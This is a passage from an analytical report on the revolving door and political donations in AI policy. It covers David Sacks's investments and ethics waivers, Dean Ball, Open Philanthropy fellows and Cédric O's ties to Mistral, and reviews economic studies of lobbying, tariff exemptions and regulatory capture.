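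The New York Times found that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. The AI waiver had listed only 11 of those as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. The White House said this was because many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way". That is hard to accept for the 41 companies with AI in their names. But the newspaper also counted companies that promoted AI services on their websites, as a large share of software firms did by 2025, so 449 probably overstates how many depended on AI policy.

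The shares Sacks kept gave him more reason to oppose laws on how businesses use AI than to oppose disclosure by frontier developers, which is the bigger problem for a claim about transparency rules. He was selling his stakes in Meta and xAI, two of the five developers that California's SB 53 covers, and in Amazon. The companies he kept that the newspaper named, such as Palantir and the drone maker Anduril, mostly apply AI and are not among the five. They would gain little if SB 53 disappeared. They had more to gain from military spending on AI, or from the removal of laws on business use of AI, such as the Colorado law that Trump singled out in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, which Sacks helped write.

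The newspaper's strongest example of a policy that helped a company was Sacks's work to remove limits on exports of Nvidia's chips. Analysts estimated that a deal he struck with the United Arab Emirates could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion in sales. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that none of his holdings benefited from the deal.

### His reply, and the 130 days

Sacks said on his podcast, *All-In*, that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". The job may well have cost him money, since he was selling during a boom, but his filings aren't enough to check the claim because they don't give the dates of the sales or the value of the AI stakes he kept.

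He also said that the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal conflict-of-interest rules, had concluded that he had no conflicts. This is doubtful, because an official needs a waiver only if there is a conflict to excuse. Hoffman said, more carefully, that the office had determined that he should sell some types of AI investment but not others. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, the White House consulted the office but made the decision itself. Trump had fired the office's director a month before that waiver. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in an NPR story carried by The Public's Radio and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance.

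In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit. Sacks had promised to spend half his time on policy, which is about 130 of the year's 260 or so weekdays. That would have left no days to spare for evening calls or weekend emails, which count if they involve more than trivial work. The White House said it counted the days on which he worked as czar but did not publish the number.

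The limit is the justification for the looser ethics rules. Congress let temporary advisers keep outside jobs on the assumption that they would not run policy year-round. Reuters reported that Sacks stayed until 26 March 2026, when he said his time as a special government employee had ended.

### After the White House

After losing his office, Sacks remained influential as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports and recommendations for the president. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) counted 12 industry executives or venture capitalists among the council's 13 members, including Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg. AIP, a federation of physics societies, found only one university scientist on the council.

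In September, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described Sacks as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump, which he had used in May to help stop the signing of the order on reviewing new models. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump gave the czar's job to Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who will also lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI.

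Sacks also endorsed Innovation Council Action, a political group that opposes AI regulation, when it launched in March 2026 with a pledge to spend $100 million on the midterm elections. Using a company filing in Utah, Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of the group's three directors are the president and chief operating officer of Craft, Sacks' venture capital firm. Craft replied that it is not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group never produced the promised money. It set up a political committee and dissolved it without raising or spending anything.

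Sacks's conduct since leaving office suggests that he was not simply serving the largest AI developers. In autumn 2026, AI companies asked the government to coordinate a slowdown in development, and he strongly opposed them, warning of "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to shut out competitors. In September he had told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) took its headline from his view of who should be responsible.

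This suggests a shared outlook, but it is a start-up investor's outlook and benefits such investors financially, so Sacks could hold it sincerely and still profit from it. His influence was also limited, even when he was in office. The White House shelved the order against state AI laws the first few times he proposed it, according to The Public's Radio.

### Dean Ball's move to OpenAI

Dean Ball moved from government to an AI developer. The Next Web described him as the author of the White House AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, though Sacks and others also worked on it. Ball left the White House in August 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The Next Web reported that he would join OpenAI as head of strategic futures on 6 July 2026, almost a year after the plan was published.

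The plan threatened the funding of states with burdensome AI rules, which suited OpenAI because it lobbied for federal action against state AI laws. But the plan also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, which gives developers more work. No public record shows that Ball was discussing a job with OpenAI while he was drafting the plan. Officials who are negotiating with a possible employer must stay out of matters that affect that employer, but the notices they give their ethics offices about such talks are not normally published.

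Ball's earlier writing makes the future-job explanation less likely. In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher turned critic of the company, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in Time. They wanted protection for whistleblowers, and they wanted developers to disclose new capabilities, the goals they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking a model is safe. The Action Plan contained no such disclosure duty. Ball may have dropped the idea to please a future employer, but a simpler explanation is that he could not get it past a White House that had just revoked Biden's order.

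Shortly before he was due to start at OpenAI, Ball said that the administration was probably overreacting, although its safety concerns were "100 percent legitimate". The criticism helped his future employer, because the government had just pressed OpenAI to restrict its Sol model. He also said he was glad that the White House was taking AI safety seriously. His work at OpenAI may matter more than his earlier work, because he knows which officials worry about what, and any company trying to influence them would find that valuable.

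### Fellows paid by Open Philanthropy

People who want stricter AI rules have also placed staff in government. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico revealed the extent of this funding in October 2023, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings for Fortune.

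Fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two of the committees that would write AI rules. One had worked at OpenAI immediately before joining the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was then planning a licensing system for AI.

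These placements raise much the same concern as Sacks's appointment, because a private party with strong views on policy paid people to work on that policy from inside government. Lazzaro called the influence covert and included no response from Open Philanthropy. But Sacks had access to more power, since he could telephone the president, while a senator's fellow can draft a bill and brief the senator. Unlike the fellows, Sacks also had stakes in hundreds of AI companies.

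Critics disagreed about how the fellows would affect the rules. Some told Politico that the network's focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would constrain companies sooner. On that view the fellows served the industry, and Open Philanthropy did have ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. But people worried about long-term dangers usually want companies to report safety tests and incidents, so fellows who shared that worry would be expected to favor stronger transparency rules. Congress had passed no such rule by late 2026, so well-placed staff were not enough to secure one, though this is little evidence about the fellows' skill or intentions.

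### Cédric O, Mistral and the EU's AI Act

European cases help separate the effects of the revolving door from those of donations because companies there give politicians much less money. France has banned corporate gifts to parties and candidates since 1995 and limits what individuals may give. Companies rely more on lobbying and personal contacts. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reported that the technology industry spent €151 million ($177 million) on lobbying the EU in a year, 55% more than in 2021. MAGA Inc. alone raised about as much in the first half of 2025.

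Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022 and had been treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. In 2023 he became a founding adviser and shareholder of Mistral, a new French AI developer. The French outlet La Lettre reported that he had paid about €176 for shares that were worth about €23 million after Mistral's funding round that December. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, including what information developers of general-purpose models would have to provide. O helped organise an open letter from European executives against the draft and warned publicly that the act could kill Mistral.

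In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Developers would still have published "model cards" describing each model, but they would not at first have faced penalties for breaking a code. France had previously supported EU regulation of AI in general, so critics suspected that O had changed France's position on behalf of his company.

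O's access to government after he left office is a more plausible concern than his seeking a job at Mistral while he was a minister, because Mistral did not exist until almost a year after he left. France's ethics authority had barred him for three years from approaching former government colleagues on behalf of his business. But in September 2023 the government appointed him to its advisory committee on generative AI, where he sat with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Because officials had already asked for his advice, he had little need to request meetings with them.

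The case against Cédric O is weaker because Germany and Italy signed the same paper as France without a similar figure of their own. Germany had an AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no developer of similar standing. Macron had also spent years promoting French start-ups and needed little persuading.

France did not get its way. The final act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and report serious incidents. But negotiators exempted open-source models, Mistral's speciality at the time, from some documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risks. This is the kind of result one would expect from past ties, although many researchers and smaller companies had also asked for the exemption.

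### What each record misses

Investigators usually have to combine several records, because none of them covers a whole career.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Financial disclosure | Assets, usually with values in broad bands | Exact values; many temporary officials' forms are confidential |
| Ethics waiver | Which conflict the government excused, and why | Whether and when promised sales took place |
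| US lobbying register | Clients, fees, issues and a lobbyist's government jobs over the past 20 years | Which officials the lobbyist met; advisers who spend under 20% of their time for a client on lobbying |
| Calendars and visitor logs | Who met whom, and when | What they discussed; private calls and dinners |
| Company filings | Directors of an organisation | Who pays for it |

Hashim found the directors of Innovation Council Action in the Utah filing, and found in the federal lobbying register that its head of government affairs had just registered as a lobbyist. Neither record lists a donor. The New York Times compared the labels Sacks's waiver gave companies with the companies' own websites, then interviewed people who had been in White House discussions. Most of what the newspaper learned about his influence on policy came from the interviews.

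Officials' calendars would be the most useful record for this question, since they can show who met an official shortly before a rule changed. But US freedom-of-information law does not cover the president's closest advisers, so nobody could have used it to obtain Sacks's calendar. The EU discloses more, because its commissioners publish their meetings with lobbyists and members of its parliament must now do the same. But much of the argument over the AI Act took place between national governments, whose ministers follow their own disclosure rules, which are often looser.

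### Studies of lobbyists, patent examiners and enforcement lawyers

Economists have studied the effects of the revolving door in fields where many people have similar careers or make similar decisions. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) used American lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to track lobbyists who had worked for a member of Congress. When a senator left office, the lobbying revenue of that senator's former staff fell by 24%, or roughly $180,000 a year for the median lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

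The study's design separates the value of access from the value of expertise. A lobbyist's knowledge of tax law doesn't change when a senator retires, so the lost revenue must reflect the lost connection. But lobbyists kept most of their revenue, which suggests that clients were also paying for knowledge or for other contacts. The study measured what clients paid, not whether they got the laws they wanted.

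In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, many of whom later join the law firms that file patent applications. The patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random within each technical field, so an examiner who expects to join a firm cannot pick that firm's best applications. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join, which is hard to explain by friendship with one employer. Later inventors cited these patents less often, a sign that the examiners had lowered their standards.

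*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015), traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission across 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later left for firms that defend companies in such cases had tougher results on average, judged by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the case named the chief executive. Their results should have been weaker if lawyers were going easy on companies to win jobs at those firms. However, the paper found signs of leniency in some groups, including lawyers based in Washington.

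The difference probably comes from what future employers want and can see. A law firm that files patent applications benefits directly from a lenient examiner, and no opposing party argues against the patent. A firm that defends companies in court wants a lawyer with a record of winning, which is public.

Officials who use a classified test to decide whether a new AI model is dangerous enough for review are in much the same position as patent examiners. They make repeated technical decisions out of public view, and the few companies affected are also the most likely to hire them. A state lawyer who sues OpenAI with the press watching is closer to the securities lawyers, and may gain more from winning than from being lenient. The studies therefore give more reason to worry about testing and enforcement decisions made out of public view than about whether a governor signs a disclosure bill.

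These studies are less informative about people like Sacks, who worked on a few large decisions that the president made himself. If hoping for a future job increased officials' chance of weakening a rule as much as it increased patent grants, researchers would need several hundred comparable decisions to detect the effect. American governments have made perhaps a dozen such decisions on AI transparency.

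The lobbyist study would be easier to repeat. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, according to one count reported by TechCentral.ie. Lobbyists file disclosures every three months, so a researcher could check whether those with ties to a particular AI official lost revenue when that official left. Sacks would be a poor first case, because he kept his access to the president after leaving.

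## What studies of many decisions find

In 2017 commentators linked one of President Trump's decisions to nearly $1 million that the energy sector had given his campaign. Jörg Spenkuch, an economist at Northwestern University, doubted the link because Trump had championed the sector since he first ran for office. Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight (2017), a magazine of the university's business school, that nobody knew "what would have happened if these corporations hadn't donated". It is also unknown whether Trump would have promised to cancel Biden's AI order without donations.

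A researcher can only guess whether donations influenced a single decision, but can estimate their influence by comparing hundreds of similar decisions, some affecting donors and some not.

### Dropped cases against technology companies

Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, published about six months into Trump's second term, tracks the federal cases he inherited against technology companies. It lists at least 142 investigations and enforcement actions against 104 companies. Officials had withdrawn 38 of these and halted nine, or 33% in all. The companies, their executives and their investors had spent $1.2 billion on political influence during and since the 2024 elections.

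That sum includes money from people whose companies' cases continued and from Democratic donors such as the former PayPal executive Reid Hoffman, who gave $31.5 million. It also includes $193.6 million that the cryptocurrency investor Justin Sun spent on the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures, which is better described as a purchase than a donation.

By October 2026 the administration had cancelled enforcement against 205 companies across all industries, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*. Public Citizen's companion investigation, *The Cost of Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, found that companies that benefited, their executives and their investors had given or pledged $210.5 million to super PACs aligned with Trump, as reported in Common Dreams' *Corporations Benefiting From Enforcement Rollback Funnelled $200M+ to Trump-Aligned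 SuperPAC* (2026).

To judge whether donations predicted these decisions, readers also need to know how often officials dropped cases against companies that had not donated. For 20 of the 47 dropped or halted actions, Public Citizen's 2025 report lists a donation to Trump's campaign, inauguration or super PACs from the company, its leaders or, in one case, its merger partner. The report lists some other tie to Trump, such as a lobbyist close to him, for ten actions and no tie for 17.

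These numbers are compatible with opposite conclusions. The table below shows two versions of the comparison between donors and non-donors. The dropped cases match the count above, but the continuing cases are invented, except for their total, which matches the real 142.

| | Dropped or halted | Continuing (invented) | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: donors | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Version A: non-donors | 27 | 75 | 26% |
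| Version B: donors | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Version B: non-donors | 27 | 35 | 44% |

Officials were almost twice as likely to drop a donor's case as a non-donor's in version A, but only a little over half as likely in version B. Someone who looked only at the dropped cases could not tell the two versions apart. Lists of donors who did well under Trump have the same problem because they leave out donors who did not benefit and people who did not donate. The Center for American Progress' *Tracking the Return on Investment of Trump's Backers*, for example, starts from people who gave money and describes the benefits they received.

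Partial data exist for companies that helped fund Trump's inauguration. Claypool (2025), in *America First?*, counted 71 such businesses facing at least 102 federal actions when Trump took office. According to Truthout's *Trump Drops or Pauses Cases Against 17 Corporations That Funded His Inauguration*, the administration had dropped or paused cases against at least 17 inauguration donors by late April 2025, which is about a quarter of the 71.

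Claypool later wrote, in the foreword to a report by Senator Murphy's office, that one-fifth of the 122 companies with dropped enforcement, or about 24, had donated to the inauguration. That would be a third of the 71 donors. The other 98 or so companies had not donated, so donors and non-donors would have done equally well if about 290 non-donors had faced enforcement at the start. If the real number was much higher, donors did better. This is only a rough guide because the two counts come from different dates. Public Citizen could probably supply the number of non-donors that faced enforcement from its database.

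For AI companies, the 2025 tables are complete enough to make the comparison. Three of the 12 that faced federal action (Scale AI, OpenAI and xAI) had a listed gift to Trump from the company or its leader. Officials dropped the cases against one of those three, Scale AI, and two of the other nine companies, HireArt and Upwork. One in three is a higher rate than two in nine, but the Labor Department closed all three cases together because they grew out of the same investigation. In effect this was one decision, which is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

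### When a whole industry benefits

Even a large gap between donors and non-donors could have causes other than donations. Of the 47 dropped or halted actions, 23 were against cryptocurrency companies, and only 27 such companies had faced action. Trump had campaigned as the industry's ally. His officials dropped the case against Coinbase, which gave $1 million to his inauguration, but they also dropped those against Immutable and Horizen Labs, for which Public Citizen lists no tie. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau froze all its investigations and cases on 3 February 2025, which helped donors such as Meta and PayPal as well as companies that had given nothing.

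A comparison across the whole technology industry would therefore partly compare cryptocurrency companies with everybody else. Comparing companies within one industry avoids this, but it could hide the effect the researcher is looking for. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $130 million in the 2024 elections. Trump, who in 2019 had described cryptocurrencies as "based on thin air", embraced them. If the industry's money helped change his mind, companies that gave nothing would have benefited about as much as those that gave millions.

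Transparency rules raise the same problem, because a company that pays to get a disclosure rule withdrawn also frees its rivals from it. Comparing OpenAI with a developer that gave nothing would not show whether OpenAI's president had influenced the decision, because the decision applied to both.

Sorting cases into dropped and continuing also misses partial favours. Google gave $1 million to the inauguration. The Justice Department kept asking for the company to sell its Chrome browser but stopped asking for it to sell its AI businesses. Meta gave the same amount but got less. Mark Zuckerberg offered $450 million to settle a monopoly case in which the Federal Trade Commission wanted $30 billion, but two senior antitrust officials persuaded Trump to let the trial go ahead.

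### Tariff exemptions and gifts to each party

Trump's first administration produced a much better set of decisions to study. After it put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, importers could ask the Office of the United States Trade Representative to exempt particular products. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) analysed 7,015 applications, of which officials approved 1,022 and rejected 5,993. Because the rejections are on record, the researchers could compare success rates directly.

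The researchers measured each company's donations in the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs. Nobody yet expected the tariffs, so companies could hardly have donated to win exemptions from them. The researchers then estimated how the chance of approval changed with a company's donations and lobbying spending, both relative to its assets.

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds* (2024), $35,000 in donations to Republican candidates from a company's political committee and executives raised its chance of getting a tariff exemption by 3.9 percentage points, from an average of 14.6% to 18.5%. Donating as little as $4,000 to Democrats reduced the chance. Companies that hired lobbyists who had worked, or would later work, in the Trump administration were also more likely to get one.

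An exemption was worth about $51 million to the median company, judging by the movement of its share price. A 3.9-point improvement in the odds was therefore worth about $2 million, a large return on $35,000. But most approvals did not depend on politics. Fotak and colleagues estimated that without political connections, officials would have approved around 930 applications, roughly 10% fewer than they did. This is a net figure, because some companies lost exemptions as a result of gifts to Democrats. Applications that met the official criteria, such as the lack of a substitute from outside China, were also more likely to succeed.

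The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most informative result. Gifts to Republicans could have helped a company by getting it a meeting in which it explained its case well, but that would not account for the penalty, since giving to Democrats would not have made its case any weaker. The researchers concluded that the pattern pointed to a quid pro quo, in which an official acts in return for something of value. "Favouritism" seems a safer word, because officials could reward friends and punish opponents without having agreed on anything with either.

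Companies that give to Republicans may differ from others in ways that matter to trade officials. To test whether such differences explained the results, the researchers left out particular states and industries and accounted for jobs. They also compared applications from different companies for the same product that had received different answers, since the merits of exempting the product should have been much the same. The results held each time. These checks make a hidden difference less likely but cannot rule it out, because donations were not made at random. The sample also contains less independent evidence than the number of applications suggests, because one importer could apply for many products.

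All the decisions also came from one administration, a limitation the researchers acknowledged in a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. At the time, they were just getting data on the few exemptions that Biden's officials had handled. This limitation matters less for the AI cases than for most others, because many of the AI cases involve the same president. But $35,000 split among Republican candidates is very different from $25 million to a super PAC, and the study can't be used to estimate the effect of the larger gift.

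By contrast, Fotak and colleagues found no relationship between donations and approvals for exemptions from Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department handled those exemptions, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Both programmes ran under the same president, so outside oversight may have kept donations from mattering, but the two programmes also covered different products and companies.

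The risk of punishment gives companies a reason to donate to both parties, as Google, Amazon and Meta did through the associations of attorneys general in 2026. That risk also makes it somewhat more plausible that Anthropic's support for stronger safeguards contributed to its harsh treatment in June 2026, although its dispute with the Pentagon could also explain the treatment.

### Share prices after close elections

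Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch used share prices to look for favours of every kind at once. If politicians reward companies that donate to them, a company's value should rise when a candidate it supported wins. But successful companies give more and tend to back likely winners, so a simple comparison would overstate how much donations help.

The researchers therefore focused on very close elections in which a company had donated to only one of the two candidates. Chance largely decides such elections, so companies whose candidate barely won should otherwise resemble those whose candidate barely lost. The data covered nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 listed companies over more than three decades. The researchers reported in their summary for the Cato Institute that the two groups' share prices moved almost identically after the vote.

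They found no effect when they looked separately at Senate races, governors' races, large and small companies, or elections before and after *Citizens United*. A second test compared Senate candidates' chances during the campaign, as measured by betting markets, with the share prices of their corporate donors. The result was nearly the same.

The main weakness is that share prices are an imprecise measure. The researchers could rule out an average benefit of more than 0.3% of a company's value for each additional supported candidate who won, but for a company worth $100 billion, a favour could still be worth up to $300 million. A company that backed the loser can also donate to the winner soon afterwards, which would shrink the gap between companies that backed winners and those that backed losers, even if donations worked.

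These results do not contradict the tariff study. An approved exemption raised a company's share price by about 0.55%, so raising the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points was worth about 0.02% of the company's value for each application. That is about one-fourteenth of the smallest effect that Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch could rule out. Officials could have given donors thousands of small favours without the share-price study detecting them.

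Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar method and got a very different answer. After close special elections to Congress, shares in companies that had donated to the winner did 1.7% to 6.8% better than shares in companies that had donated to the loser. Special elections happen at unusual times, so investors may notice them more and other news is less likely to interfere. But there are few of them, and the estimate is hard to believe because it implies that one more friend in Congress is worth three to twelve times as much as winning a tariff exemption. The later study, which covers far more elections, deserves more weight.

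Investors also do not appear to value the ability to donate very highly. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examines how share prices moved when regulators and courts changed the rules for corporate giving. These decisions affected hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but the value of the companies that gave did not noticeably change. The paper concludes that the idea that donations buy very high returns is "almost surely wrong". But share prices may have stayed steady because investors expected companies to find other ways to spend the money.

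This method is also hard to apply to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when officials made the decisions described in earlier sections, and a disclosure rule costs Google or Meta too little to move their share prices.

### Meetings with members of Congress

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) ran an experiment to address the problem of missing comparisons, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. The attendees were local constituents who had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that they were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents.

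Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when told they would be meeting donors. Because the offices that were told this were chosen at random, neither the attendees' views nor the politicians' sympathies can explain the difference. This is the strongest evidence that donations lead to access.

Kalla and Broockman's experiment covered one organisation and one bill, and senior officials attended few of the meetings in either group, so the exact ratio is uncertain. They also did not measure whether the meetings changed anybody's position. Well-timed access can matter a great deal, as it did for David Sacks in May 2026, but many meetings have no effect.

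### Amendments and comments on federal rules

*Fundraising for Favors?* (Amy McKay, 2018) found that senators were more likely to offer an amendment that a lobbyist had requested if that lobbyist had helped raise money for them. In 2009, while the Senate Finance Committee was drafting its part of the Affordable Care Act, health companies and other groups sent it letters asking for particular changes. McKay compared the letters with the amendments that committee members offered and with records of which lobbyists had hosted fundraising events for which senators.

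This study comes closer than the others to the allegation about Governor Hochul, since it concerns the people who host fundraisers and the detailed text of a bill. But lobbyists raise money for politicians they already agree with, and McKay could not assign the fundraisers at random. The study also covers only one committee and one bill, and an amendment that a senator offers may not pass.

Companies can also influence a rule by paying somebody else to comment on it. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2021) matched grants from companies' charitable foundations with comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after receiving a grant, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the donor company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. The agency's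 explanation of its final rule was closer in wording to the company's comment if nonprofits with recent grants from the company had commented too.

An agency may take a company's argument more seriously if an apparently independent charity agrees. The study cannot show this for certain, because companies give to charities that share their interests, and an agency can discuss a comment at length and then reject it. But it identifies a route to influence that does not appear in campaign finance records, because charitable grants are not political donations.

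A similar study of the Commerce Department's reporting rule could compare the 2024 comments with the grants that the commenters had received. It could not determine which arguments the department had accepted, because the department never published a final rule explaining this.

### Votes in Congress

The oldest and largest group of studies is about whether donations change how legislators vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 of them in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* In roughly three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against the donors' wishes. They also analysed congressional voting records themselves and found that legislators' parties and settled views accounted for most of the differences in their votes, while donations explained very little.

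They argued that this fits the small size of political donations. If $35,000 could reliably buy a vote worth millions, companies would spend far more than they do. They thought most donors give for much the same reasons that they vote or volunteer. The review predates the super PACs that *Citizens United* made possible, so it cannot show how legislators respond to a group with $100 million. It also covers only the final stage of lawmaking. A bill that donors dislike may never reach a vote, or a committee may first remove the parts they object to.

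Most donations also go to the candidates who need them least. *The Jeffords Effect*, a paper on what donors hope to gain, cites a 1980 study by Welch, which found that most money went to incumbents rather than close races. Donors who only wanted to change who won would have concentrated on the close races. Leading the Future's preference for favourites in 2026 therefore suggests it wanted goodwill from future members of Congress as well as victories. American law allows donors to spend money to affect an election, within limits, but forbids them to give a contribution in exchange for the way a politician governs.

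### Why the results differ

The studies look less contradictory when one considers who was watching each decision and how many people it affected.

| Decision | Oversight | Link with donations |
|---|---|---|
| Final votes in Congress | Voters, parties and journalists | Usually none |
| Steel and aluminium exemptions | An inspector general | None |
| Exemptions for Chinese goods | Little | Gifts to Republicans helped, gifts to Democrats hurt |
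| Amendments offered in committee | Mostly specialists | Positive, for lobbyists' fundraisers |
| Meetings with senior officials | Almost none | Positive, in an experiment |

A legislator who votes for a donor's bill has to defend the vote to party leaders and constituents, and an opponent can use it in an advertisement. An official who exempts one importer's product from a tariff runs little risk of either. The exemption also benefits a single company, which therefore has a reason to pay for it.

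Secrecy may matter less than whether anybody can intervene. Investors seem to have known that the tariff exemptions favoured Republican donors, but the favouritism continued. Fotak and colleagues found that share prices barely moved when a company with a good chance of approval received its exemption, but rose by about 2% when an unlikely applicant succeeded. Prices already reflected the favouritism before the exemptions were granted.

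The studies also measure different stages of policymaking, from access to officials to votes. A donation could triple a company's chance of a meeting and still have almost no effect on policy if the official hears from both sides or has already decided. Kalla and Broockman's finding about access is therefore compatible with the weak results for votes, and it doesn't prove that donors get the policies they want.

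This suggests looking for the effect of AI money in details that few people follow. If donations affected SB 53, for example, they are more likely to have influenced the late edit about stolen model weights, which nobody has admitted to writing, than Governor Newsom's decision to sign the bill.

The government's new arrangements for reviewing AI models before release look even more like the tariff exemptions. Officials decide case by case, and out of public view, which models to restrict, how long to keep them and which companies may have early access. Each decision can help one developer and hurt another, so each company has its own reason to seek favour. Researchers could repeat the tariff study for AI if the government published a list of the requests and outcomes, but it has not done so.

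### Research on industry influence over AI policy

Research on AI policy has mostly described how companies try to influence governments. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers asked them about regulatory capture, defined as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest.

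Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten and control of information in nine. Influence through the industry's high status and influence through the media each came up in seven. The researchers had also listed donations as a possible channel, but donations were not among these six.

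This is weak evidence that donations do not matter. The interviews took place before the 2024 election and more than a year before Leading the Future existed, so the experts had seen little of the money described in this reference. People who work on policy also see hearings and lobbyists' papers every week but rarely see what happens at fundraisers. Still, the answers are a reminder that a company can shape a rule without giving anybody money. For instance, officials who accept that the main issue is competition with China may weaken a disclosure rule without any donor asking them to.

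Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared that regulation would be too weak or absent. They also disagreed about what AI regulation is for, naming 14 goals. That makes capture hard to measure, because it depends on what the public interest is. It is easier to establish whether officials narrowed a published rule, even if people disagree about whether they should have.

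Birhane, Angius and colleagues gave a more critical account in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (June 2026). They listed 27 ways companies can gain control over regulation, then looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. The most common were efforts to shape public debate and efforts to get around existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach.

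Those are close to the reasons Trump gave for his order against state AI laws, which suggests that the categories describe something real. But a count of instances in the news measures what journalists chose to report, which seldom includes failed attempts. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that their work was descriptive and did not measure how much capture occurs.

They also show how easy it is to get details of donations wrong. They wrote in their introduction that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple had each given $1 million to Trump's political campaign. Federal law bars companies from doing that. The gifts went to his inauguration, and Apple's came from its chief executive. A study that tried to link particular gifts to particular decisions would have to identify the donor and recipient of each gift correctly.

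Neither group tested whether donations predict officials' decisions on AI. Birhane and colleagues found little academic research on corporate capture by the large AI companies, and noted that advocacy and civil society groups had done most of the work on AI regulation. Public Citizen's enforcement count and The Lever's investigation of the reporting rule are typical of that work. Both collect facts nobody else had put together, but they start from cases where companies got what they wanted.

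### Too few decisions on AI

The small number of decisions on AI transparency, about a dozen, is a more basic obstacle than the lack of researchers. A researcher would need roughly 1,400 decisions involving donors and as many involving non-donors to reliably detect an effect as large as the one in the tariff study.

Twelve decisions are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. Suppose that affected companies had donated before six of the decisions and not before the other six. If officials weakened all six rules in the first group and one in the second, the difference would pass the usual statistical test, which requires that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. If they weakened two in the second group instead of one, the difference would narrowly fail. The real record is harder to use than this example because officials weakened most of the rules examined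 in earlier sections, leaving few intact ones for comparison.

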